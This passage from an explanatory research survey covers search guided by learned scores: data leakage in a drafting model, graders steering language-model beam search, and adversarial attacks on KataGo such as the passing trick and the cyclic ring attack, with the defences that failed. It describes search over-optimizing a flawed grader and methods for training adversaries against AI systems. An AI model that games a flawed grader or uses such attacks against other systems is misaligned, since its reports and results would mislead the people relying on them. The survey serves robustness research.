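Segan and colleagues could now rerun the search with true values in place of the learned ones, which is almost the test for error exploitation described earlier. The table gives the result of this rerun and the loss from forbidding rare teams, both in percentage points of true win probability. The intervals reflect differences between worlds in the first two rows and between eight training runs in the other rows.

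| Change | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Give the search true values | +1.6 | +0.2 to +3.6 |
| Forbid rare teams to a search with true values | -3.0 | -5.2 to -1.7 |
| Forbid rare teams to the ordinary policy | -2.6 | -3.2 to -2.1 |
| Forbid rare teams to a policy trained under the same ban | -1.1 | -1.3 to -0.9 |

The model's errors lowered the search's score by 1.6 points on average, with losses ranging from almost nothing in some worlds to six points in others. Exploitation probably accounts for only part of this loss, because true values also help the search find good teams that the model underrated. In a separate test, the researchers generated new results inside a world, trained a new model on them and searched with it. The search's estimates were 0.6 points below the true values on average, with an interval from 1.8 below to 0.2 above. So the search missed some good teams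 because of the model's errors, but it didn't systematically overestimate the teams it chose.

Forbidding rare teams did more harm than the errors, lowering results by 2.2 to 2.7 points in most of the settings tested. Even a search with perfect information lost three points under the ban, because many rare teams are good. With a threshold of 200 appearances instead of 25, the loss was six points. The ban would be worthwhile only if every rare team were about 4.5 points worse than the model predicts, but results from real matches suggest that the excess error is at most about two points.

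Training the policy under the ban worked better. The policy learned which common teams were good, so it lost less when it had to choose among them. With 200 search simulations per pick, it produced rare teams only 0.3% of the time and was about as strong as the unrestricted policy (0.8 points better, with an interval from 0.5 worse to 2.0 better). Penalising scores on which 20 different models disagreed helped little, since more than 70% of the search's teams were still rare.

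The simulated worlds are less reliable for the search's teams than for human ones. When Segan and colleagues refitted their formula to results from a known world, its 90% intervals contained the true value for 89–90% of human teams but only 63–89% of the search's teams. The 1.6-point loss could therefore be too low or too high. Subject to that uncertainty, replacing the exact final score with a learned one did limited damage in this case, largely because the learned score was nearly as accurate just outside the data as inside it.

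### When the model has seen the answers

The same study has a clear case of exploitation, caused by a mistake in preparing the data. The win-probability model takes as input statistics such as how often two heroes have won together. If these statistics include the match the model is learning to predict, they reveal part of the answer. For example, if a pair has played together only once, a win rate of 100% means they won that match. The model then learns to give such figures far too much weight.

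Segan and colleagues normally prevent this leak by calculating the statistics for each training match from other matches. For comparison, they also trained models with the leak. In one test on about 952,000 matches, the leaky model had an accuracy of 59.7% on its own validation data but 56.2% on separate matches, where the clean model reached 57.0%. With an eighth of the data, the leaky model's accuracy rose to 67.8% on its validation data and fell to 53.3% on separate matches.

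The researchers then trained drafting programs against each kind of model with increasing amounts of search. They scored the resulting teams with the model used in the search and with three independent models trained only on later matches. The table shows the average predicted chance of beating a program that imitates human drafters.

| Simulations per move in training | Clean model's own score | Judges | Leaky model's own score | Judges |
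|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 72.3% | 66.5% | 74.2% | 65.6% |
| 400 | 74.0% | 66.2% | 78.5% | 65.3% |
| 800 | 75.1% | 66.5% | 81.1% | 63.6% |

With the leaky model, more search raised the program's own score by almost seven points and lowered the judges' score by two. At 800 simulations, 27% of the leaky model's teams had a basic flaw, such as no healer, compared with 8% of the clean model's. The judges are also learned models, and one trained on the mode without a draft did not score these teams lower. But teams with such flaws lose unusually often in real matches.

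Even with the clean model, the extra search improved only the program's own score. The judges' scores stayed flat, although the researchers had expected them to rise by about 1.6 points, based on how the two scores usually relate.

Longer search did less harm during drafting than during training. In a separate experiment with a policy that imitates human players, Segan and colleagues increased the search from 1,024 to 16,384 simulations. The large leaky model's own score rose from 75.4% to 83.4% and the judges' score rose from 64.4% to 67.1%, so the search helped, but by much less than the model's own score indicated. The small leaky model's own score reached 94.1%, while the judges' score stopped improving at about 61%.

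For programs trained on half of the data with a leaky model, raising the training search from 200 to 800 simulations lowered the judges' score from 68.6% to 60.7%. With no real matches to correct it, expert iteration trained the policy network to prefer whatever the model scored too highly.

Comparing several networks did not reveal the problem, because all four had been trained on the same leaky statistics and shared the same error. Their predictions differed by less than one percentage point. The clean program avoided this error because its designers trained and tested its evaluator on results that had not leaked into its inputs.

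### Language models and learned graders

Some programs apply search to written reasoning. A language model proposes the next step of a solution, a second learned model (the grader) scores it, and the search continues from the high-scoring steps. The next position is exact because it is the text so far plus the new step. But the search can't check the final answer, so it relies on the grader throughout.

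Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, measured how well this works on five sets of problems with known answers. They used a small language model specialised in mathematics and a grader that estimates whether each step is correct. Their beam search kept five partial solutions at a time, tried five next steps for each, and discarded all but the five highest-scoring extended solutions.

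The table gives the percentage of correct answers. In the "vote" column, the same search selects its final answer by majority vote among its finished solutions instead of by highest score. The last column uses a different grader, which predicts whether a partial solution will lead to the right answer.

| Problems | No search | Step grader | Step grader, vote | Outcome grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
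| MATH (competition mathematics) | 70.6 | 77.4 | 78.4 | 80.1 |
| OlympiadBench (harder mathematics) | 33.6 | 38.5 | 41.1 | 43.8 |
| ScienceQA | 56.0 | 44.8 | 62.1 | 64.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 35.1 | 31.1 | 46.7 | 49.9 |
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 44.2 | 38.0 | 56.6 | 55.0 |

The grader was trained on problems like those in MATH, and searching with it improved results on both sets of mathematics problems. On the other three sets, search gave fewer correct answers than a single attempt without search.

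Fadeeva and colleagues also varied the size of the search on 100 problems from each of three sets, increasing the number of solutions and next steps from one to eight. On MATH, beam search remained competitive with the other methods. With the step grader, its accuracy began to fall at a size of about three on ScienceQA and about five on OlympiadBench. The samples are small, but the trend fits the full results.

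Voting removed most of the damage with the same search and grader. On ScienceQA, it raised accuracy from 44.8% to 62.1%. Choosing the highest-scoring solution relies on the grader for the final choice, whereas a vote needs several solutions to agree. AlphaZero gets some similar protection from playing the most-visited move.

The outcome grader also did much better than the step grader. The researchers trained it by continuing each partial solution ten times and recording how often the continuations reached the known correct answer, much as AlphaZero's value network is trained on game results. A step grader can give a high score to a step that is correct but useless, such as restating the problem. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the search multiplied the step grader's scores together but used the outcome grader's score directly.

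In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) compared two sources of scores, using the same three language models and the same beam search on 5,975 questions. With a trained step grader, widening the beam from one solution to four raised accuracy from 42.3% to 51.2%, from 59.2% to 65.4%, and from 71.7% to 75.1%. When each language model instead scored its own output by how predictable it found the text, the wider beam left accuracy level for one model and lowered it by 3.9 and 5.4 points for the others.

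Dalal and colleagues explain the falls by the optimizer's curse. If one correct step has a true quality Δ above its rivals, and every score has independent noise with a standard deviation of σ, they estimate that search helps only up to about

$$1+\exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

candidates. This gives 2 candidates when Δ equals σ, 8 when it is twice σ, and 91 when it is three times σ. The formula captures how strongly the useful amount of search depends on the grader's accuracy. But equal and independent noise can't make the highest-scoring step a worse bet than a random one, as the fifty-move example showed. If the falls are real, predictability probably favours certain kinds of wrong step. The largest fall is also uncertain, with a standard error of 3.4 points in the wider search.

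Unlike AlphaZero's search, beam search also can't return to a solution it has discarded. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) found that 77–89% of failed searches had at some point discarded every partial solution that could still have succeeded. This risk grows with the length of the solution. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyses a search that keeps one solution at a time and shows that the chances of surviving each step multiply. If each of 20 steps carried a 5% risk of losing the path to the right answer, only 36% of searches would stay on it.

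Monte Carlo tree search doesn't permanently discard partial solutions, but it didn't solve the problem. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi tested it on 23 sets of mathematics problems in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025). Each simulation continued to a final answer, and the search averaged the grader's scores for those answers. It got 71.2% right. Writing eight separate solutions and picking the one whose last step scored highest got 72.7% right. This used less computation, and the difference in accuracy was not significant.

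The grader was most reliable near the end of a solution. Its score correlated with the correctness of the answer at about 0.5 there and 0.37 ten steps earlier, so a search that relies on early scores uses the grader where it is least reliable. The grader also missed many correct final answers. At least one of the eight solutions was right 79.8% of the time, so checking final answers exactly would have gained about seven points over the grader's choice without any tree search.

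## Attacks on Go programs that survive search

The fifth premise is that the positions that arise in play resemble those in the program's training. This is largely true in ordinary games, because strong opponents choose moves much like the program's own. But an opponent can steer the game towards positions that self-play seldom reaches and that the value network misjudges. Researchers have trained programs to do this, and the best of them beat a superhuman Go program most of the time, even when the superhuman program searches ten million positions before each move.

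### Training an adversary against a fixed victim

Wang and colleagues trained a program, the adversary, to beat one fixed copy of KataGo, the victim. In a game, the adversary could only place stones or pass. It could run the victim's network on any position and read the output, but it had no access to the network's weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a Go program can attack it this way.

The training followed AlphaZero's method with three changes:

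- The adversary played all its games against the victim instead of itself, and learned only from its own turns.
- When its search looked ahead, it took the replies from the victim's policy network instead of its own.
- The victim became stronger in stages. The adversary first faced early KataGo networks without search, then later ones, then the latest network with a search that grew from 2 to 131,072 visits per move. (Go programmers measure a search in visits, and one visit is roughly one simulation.)

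The adversary started from random play. Its network had 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in the strongest victim, and it used 600 search visits per move.

Predicting the victim's replies from its policy network takes little compute, but the prediction is wrong when the victim's search picks a different move from the one its policy network favors. The researchers also tried an exact method that runs the victim's full search at each of the victim's turns in the adversary's tree. This multiplies the compute by the victim's search budget, so they used it only for small tests.

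A stronger Go program would also beat KataGo, but its wins would reveal little about KataGo's specific weaknesses. Wang and colleagues therefore checked that their adversaries were otherwise bad at Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat both of the main adversaries. The stronger one played more than 2,300 games on the KGS server, where it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. Amateurs can therefore beat an adversary that beats KataGo, even though KataGo beats professionals.

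### A passing trick that search defeats

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass consecutively. Human players then agree which stones are lost and remove them, but the rules in these tests mostly score the board as it stands. The adversary fenced off one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo could easily have captured them. KataGo passed without capturing them, the adversary passed next, and KataGo got no points for areas that still contained the adversary's stones.

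This attack beat the raw network in 1,047 of 1,048 games, and training it took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's value network always put its chance of winning above 99.5% after its last move before the end. On average, it predicted a win by about 134 points when KataGo was one move away from losing by about 86. The adversary's much smaller network predicted the same results almost perfectly, so a network can learn to judge these positions if its training includes them.

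When the victim searched with eight visits, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%. Simulating the victim's search exactly raised the rate to 88% at eight visits, but it dropped to 8% at 16 visits, and the method stopped working at 32. Search also weakened cruder attacks. A program that played random moves near the edge won 45% of its games as White against KataGo's raw network, but almost none once KataGo used four visits.

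A small amount of search was probably enough because the rules score a finished game exactly. If KataGo's search explores a pass, the adversary's pass on the next move ends the game, and the search gets the true result from the rules. It therefore needed to look only two moves ahead to avoid relying on the value network, which was badly wrong.

Wang and colleagues also blocked the trick with a rule that stops KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The passing adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games. The rule created a new weakness, because passing can be the only safe choice in a seki, the standoff described earlier. Another adversary learned to set up sekis and beat the defended program, though it lost to the version without the rule.

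### The cyclic attack

Training against the defended program produced a very different attack. In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to it are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty.

The adversary first places a small group that looks lost. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. The adversary then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo can still save the ring, usually by capturing the small group, but it plays elsewhere because it rates the ring as safe. The adversary fills the ring's last liberties, captures it and takes an unbeatable lead.

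In one game against KataGo with 1,600 visits, the adversary played so badly at first that KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. The adversary began the small group at move 20, started to surround the ring at move 74, and took more than 100 moves to finish. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find.

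The table shows how the attack fared as KataGo searched longer. "Defended" refers to the version that can't lose by passing early.

| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Adversary's wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | defended | 1,048 of 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | defended | 1,007 of 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | undefended | 973 of 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | undefended | 41 of 50 | 82% |
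| 10 million | undefended | 36 of 50 | 72% |

KataGo becomes superhuman at a little over 128 visits, and a ten-million-visit search takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The last two rows are based on only 50 games each. Their 95% confidence intervals are about 69–91% and 58–84%, so the difference between them could be due to chance. KataGo also ran these long searches on many parallel threads, which weakens it slightly for a given number of visits.

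Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, though an earlier version that took 7.6% already won 94% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 visits per move. The adversary gained nothing from searching more than 600 visits per move, which suggests that it doesn't win by looking further ahead than KataGo.

### Why a longer search misses the capture

The value network evaluates a ring that is about to die as safe in almost every position the search reaches. Because these positions share the same error, averaging their values does not remove it. In the games the adversary won, KataGo's estimated win probability typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture.

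Wang and colleagues confirmed that the closed ring causes the misjudgement. They compared pairs of positions in which changing or moving a stone or two opened the ring but left the true state of the game almost unchanged. Many KataGo networks evaluated the two positions very differently. Wu, KataGo's developer, suggests that the network counts a group's liberties by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring, the information returns to where it started, so the network may count the same liberties several times. The researchers traced the difference to a few components in one of the network's later layers. This is consistent with a specific fault of this kind but doesn't confirm Wu's explanation.

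The capture would expose the error, since the stones would then be off the board. But the search must first find the moves that lead to the capture, and the network gives little weight to moves that attack a group it evaluates as safe.

Suppose the adversary needs three quiet moves before the capture becomes obvious. KataGo's policy network gives each of them a prior of 1%, and its value network scores every position before the capture the same. With KataGo's constant of 1.1 and its penalty of 0.2 for unvisited moves, the search first tries a quiet move after n visits to the position, where

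$$1.1 \times 0.01 \times \sqrt{n} \;=\; 0.2 + \frac{1.1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The right side is the penalty plus the bonus that the other moves still receive, and the solution is about 500 visits. From then on, the quiet move gets 1% of the visits, in proportion to its prior, because all the moves have the same score. Each further quiet move therefore requires a search a hundred times longer, about 50,000 visits for the second and about 5 million for the third, even if KataGo's replies in between are always the expected ones.

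The adversary's training favoured traps too deep for the victim's search. Partway through training, the adversary won by attacking large groups that KataGo could still save until the last move before capture. This worked against the raw network but almost never against KataGo searching with 4,096 visits. The adversary began to beat longer searches consistently only late in training, when the rings it built left more moves between KataGo's last chance to save them and their capture.

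### What more search did improve

Infinite search would remove the weakness, as the convergence argument implies. To test realistic amounts of search, Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits. A Go expert on the team picked the last position in each game from which KataGo could still have won, preferring positions where the right and wrong moves were clear. The table shows which kind of move KataGo ranked first with longer searches. An inconclusive move only postpones the decision.

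| Visits | Correct | Inconclusive | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

Search clearly corrected errors in these games, but they came from an early adversary that had trained against KataGo using at most 256 visits. The final adversary set deeper traps. In 25 of the early adversary's wins, the fastest possible capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to prevent it. In 25 of the final adversary's wins against KataGo using ten million visits, the average was 8.4 moves.

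The researchers then took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits and gave it a billion visits on each. It still chose a losing move in all five.

The falling win rates in the earlier table therefore have more than one cause. KataGo finds some of the traps when it searches longer, but the adversary also makes more mistakes of its own, because it predicts KataGo's replies as if KataGo did not search. The adversary lost nine of its 50 games against KataGo with a million visits. In five of those losses, it had reached a winning position and then let KataGo escape. When the researchers had it simulate some of KataGo's search, it found the right move in all five, although one required simulating 100,000 visits. If it had won those five games, its record would have been 46 wins out of 50.

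A third possible cause is that KataGo forms fewer rings when it searches longer, without judging them any better. The ten-position test rules this out as the only benefit of longer search, because the rings were already on the board.

### Other programs and human attackers

Wang and colleagues also tested the adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero with 40,000 visits and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo with 80,000. The adversary's search still modeled its opponent as KataGo, so it often predicted the wrong reply. Even the best human players almost never win a normal game against these programs.

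People adapt the method better than the adversary does. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on KGS at the time, a version of KataGo run by someone else. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits. Other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

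The human results make some explanations of the weakness unlikely. The attack doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves or on access to the victim's network, and a person can learn it from one program and use it on another.

Two other teams attacked similar programs at about the same time. One of them, Timbers and colleagues (2022), used a method similar to Wang and colleagues' to train an opponent against a private copy of AlphaZero. The opponent won 90% of games against the network without search and 65% against the network searching with 800 visits. No human has played that copy, but Wang and colleagues estimate that at 800 visits it was between the level of the world's top 300 players and slightly superhuman.

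Lan, Zhang and colleagues, in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, altered positions instead of training an opponent. They added two moves that barely changed KataGo's evaluation at 800 visits but made it play badly when it searched with fewer than 50. Wang and colleagues object that the altered positions are unrealistic, because the move history implies that KataGo has just played a bad move. Neither result showed that an attack could work against a program searching far more than it needs to for superhuman play.

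### Three defences

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of training games from positions with rings. Within about five months, the original adversary won none of 400 games against KataGo with search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks. The retrained adversary won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000 visits, still by capturing rings.

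Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. They trained new adversaries against each defended program, which is a harder test than replaying old attacks. The table gives the adversaries' win rates. Its compute column compares the total compute used to train each adversary, including the earlier adversary it started from, with the compute used to train the program it attacked.

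| Defence | New attack | Compute | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded positions, December 2023 | gift | 6% | 91% | – | – |
| Seeded positions, December 2023 | cyclic ("continuous") | 13% | – | 65% | 27% |
| Seeded positions, May 2024 | cyclic ("big") | 9% | – | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | cyclic (ninth adversary) | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
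| Nine rounds of adversarial training | cyclic ("atari") | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | cyclic ("stall") | 9% | 91% | 5% | – |
| Vision transformer | cyclic | 467% | – | – | 78% |

The first defence was KataGo's own adversarial training, which had by then grown to a few tenths of a percent of its training games. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the first two attacks in the table. By May, the continuous attack's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift attack's from 91% to zero at 512. Tseng and colleagues then trained a 2023 adversary for another 293 GPU-days (days of work by one V100 graphics processor, the unit for all their compute figures), producing the big attack, which captures a larger, oblong ring. KataGo's own training had taken about 41,500 GPU-days.

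The second defence alternated between training KataGo and training a new adversary for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. A new adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against each adversary at 256 visits, and it kept beating the earlier ones. But the ninth adversary still won 42% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits, although it had trained against KataGo at no more than 512. It also won 36% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits, although it had not trained against that version.

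A human would respond to the rings in all nine rounds in the same way, but KataGo apparently learned to recognise particular kinds of ring without learning the general idea. The training also weakened its ordinary play somewhat, since the final program lost 66% of its games to the original KataGo when both used 4,096 visits.

Over the nine rounds, defending took 282 GPU-days and attacking took 5,114, about 18 times as much. A defender can therefore repair any known attack with relatively little compute, but finding new attacks to train against takes much more. Tseng and colleagues suggest that faster ways of finding attacks might let a defender train against enough of them to become secure.

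For the third defence, the researchers trained a new Go program from scratch with a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network. A convolutional network builds up its representation of the board from small neighbouring areas, which seemed a plausible reason for KataGo to miss a large ring, whereas a vision transformer can relate distant points directly. They estimate that the new program is superhuman at 65,536 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary, without further training, won 2.5% of its games against the new program at 512 visits. After 409 GPU-days of further training, less than the 563 spent on the transformer, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The table gives 467% because it includes the adversary's earlier training against KataGo.

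### Attacks that fade and attacks that last

The gift, atari and stall attacks work against victims that use 512 visits, well above the superhuman level, but are much weaker against longer searches. The adversaries won between 13% and 29% of games at 512 visits even without any search of their own, so they do not need to search more than the victim to win.

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, predicting that it can recapture one. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and one of the adversary's lost groups comes back to life. Pelrine could reproduce this against the raw network but failed when KataGo used 256 or 512 visits. He found that KataGo has to search the area enough to choose the gift but not enough to find what follows, and that the number of moves it must look ahead is small and fixed. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's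 summary of its research, similarly thought that the gift and atari attacks work by delaying the collapse until just beyond what the network can predict.

A cyclic attack has no such fixed depth. The attacker can arrange the stones so that KataGo's last chance to save the ring comes many moves before the capture. Pelrine used the big attack to beat the December 2023 KataGo at 4,096 visits on his third attempt, and he also beat the transformer at 65,536 visits. The continuous attack was harder to copy, and he needed more than 20 attempts to win once at 512 visits.

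Tseng and colleagues also compared how much extra search helps against an adversary with how much it helps in ordinary play. They had each program play a copy of itself, giving the program more and more visits while the copy's number stayed fixed. Extra search raised the program's win rate against the copy faster than against the strongest adversaries, so search was less efficient at correcting the errors these adversaries exploit than the errors in normal games.

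On a small board, a modest amount of search can correct the same kind of error. The researchers built an 11×11 position that contains a ring and in which Black is winning. At 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When they changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%, close to the truth. With the ring intact, increasing the search to 2,048 visits lowered the estimate to 6.5%. The cyclic attacks in these studies almost never worked on boards smaller than 11×11, probably because a small board leaves less room to put the capture beyond the reach of search.

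### Is self-play the cause?

Since changing the network type didn't help, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. If both copies of the program evaluate an endangered ring as safe, neither attacks it, and the games contain little evidence that the evaluation is wrong.

Several results fit this explanation. The open-source programs known to be vulnerable were all trained roughly as AlphaZero was. The transformer became vulnerable early in its training and lost to the original adversary more often as it grew stronger, so more self-play did not remove the weakness. KataGo learned to handle particular rings once its training included them, which shows that its network can represent at least part of the right answer.

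But nobody in these studies trained an equally strong Go program by another method, so the results can't separate the effect of self-play from a general weakness of neural networks. Tseng and colleagues acknowledge this, and they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would solve the problem. *ResTNet* (2024) describes a network with both convolutional and transformer layers, trained on existing games instead of its own. It resisted the cyclic adversary better than a convolutional network, which lost about 70% of the time on average, but it remained vulnerable. This is only weak evidence against the self-play explanation, because many of those games came from programs trained by self-play.

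Self-play explains well why the error went unnoticed for years, but it explains less fully why the error is so hard to repair. In the nine-round defence, almost a fifth of the games were against an opponent that deliberately built rings, yet the program still failed to generalise to new ones. Either nine similar adversaries provide too little variety, or the networks learn each new pattern too narrowly whatever opponent they face.

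The most direct test would be to train a Go program against a varied population of opponents, or with a method designed to approach an equilibrium, a way of playing that no opponent can exploit. Idealised versions of self-play reach an equilibrium, but that guarantee doesn't cover the training used for KataGo. Researchers have used equilibrium methods successfully in poker and the board game Stratego. Another possibility is to let the program keep learning while under attack, since all these adversaries trained against a victim that could not adapt.

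### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues tested dates from May 2024. They did not attack the larger and stronger type of network that KataGo began releasing that month. In tests up to 2024, each repair worked against old attacks but failed against new ones, which supports Wu's view that added examples can't cover every kind of ring.

In August 2026, the Chinese champion Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said on a livestream that people can now beat the strongest Go programs by playing dumb. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report, he described confusing moves that lead the program on until it collapses, and said the method works even when the program starts nine stones ahead. His description closely matches the cyclic attack and Pelrine's nine-stone win. His remarks show that a top professional thinks the weakness remains,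 but they aren't a test of any current network.

A month earlier, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, had beaten KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the second game, values this head start at about 17 points. Shin had five hours per game plus extra time for each move, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not think during his turns. 강's *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026) reports that Shin lost the first game badly, then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5.

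Shin's wins are evidence of KataGo's strength in ordinary play rather than its robustness to attack. In the second game he chose a long opening sequence that left less of the board open for a comeback, then protected his lead. An attacker who uses rings needs no head start and can give the program one. Pelrine won after giving KataGo nine stones, while Shin received two and won his match narrowly. This contrast shows how much the difficulty of beating such a program depends on whether the game stays close to the positions it learned from.
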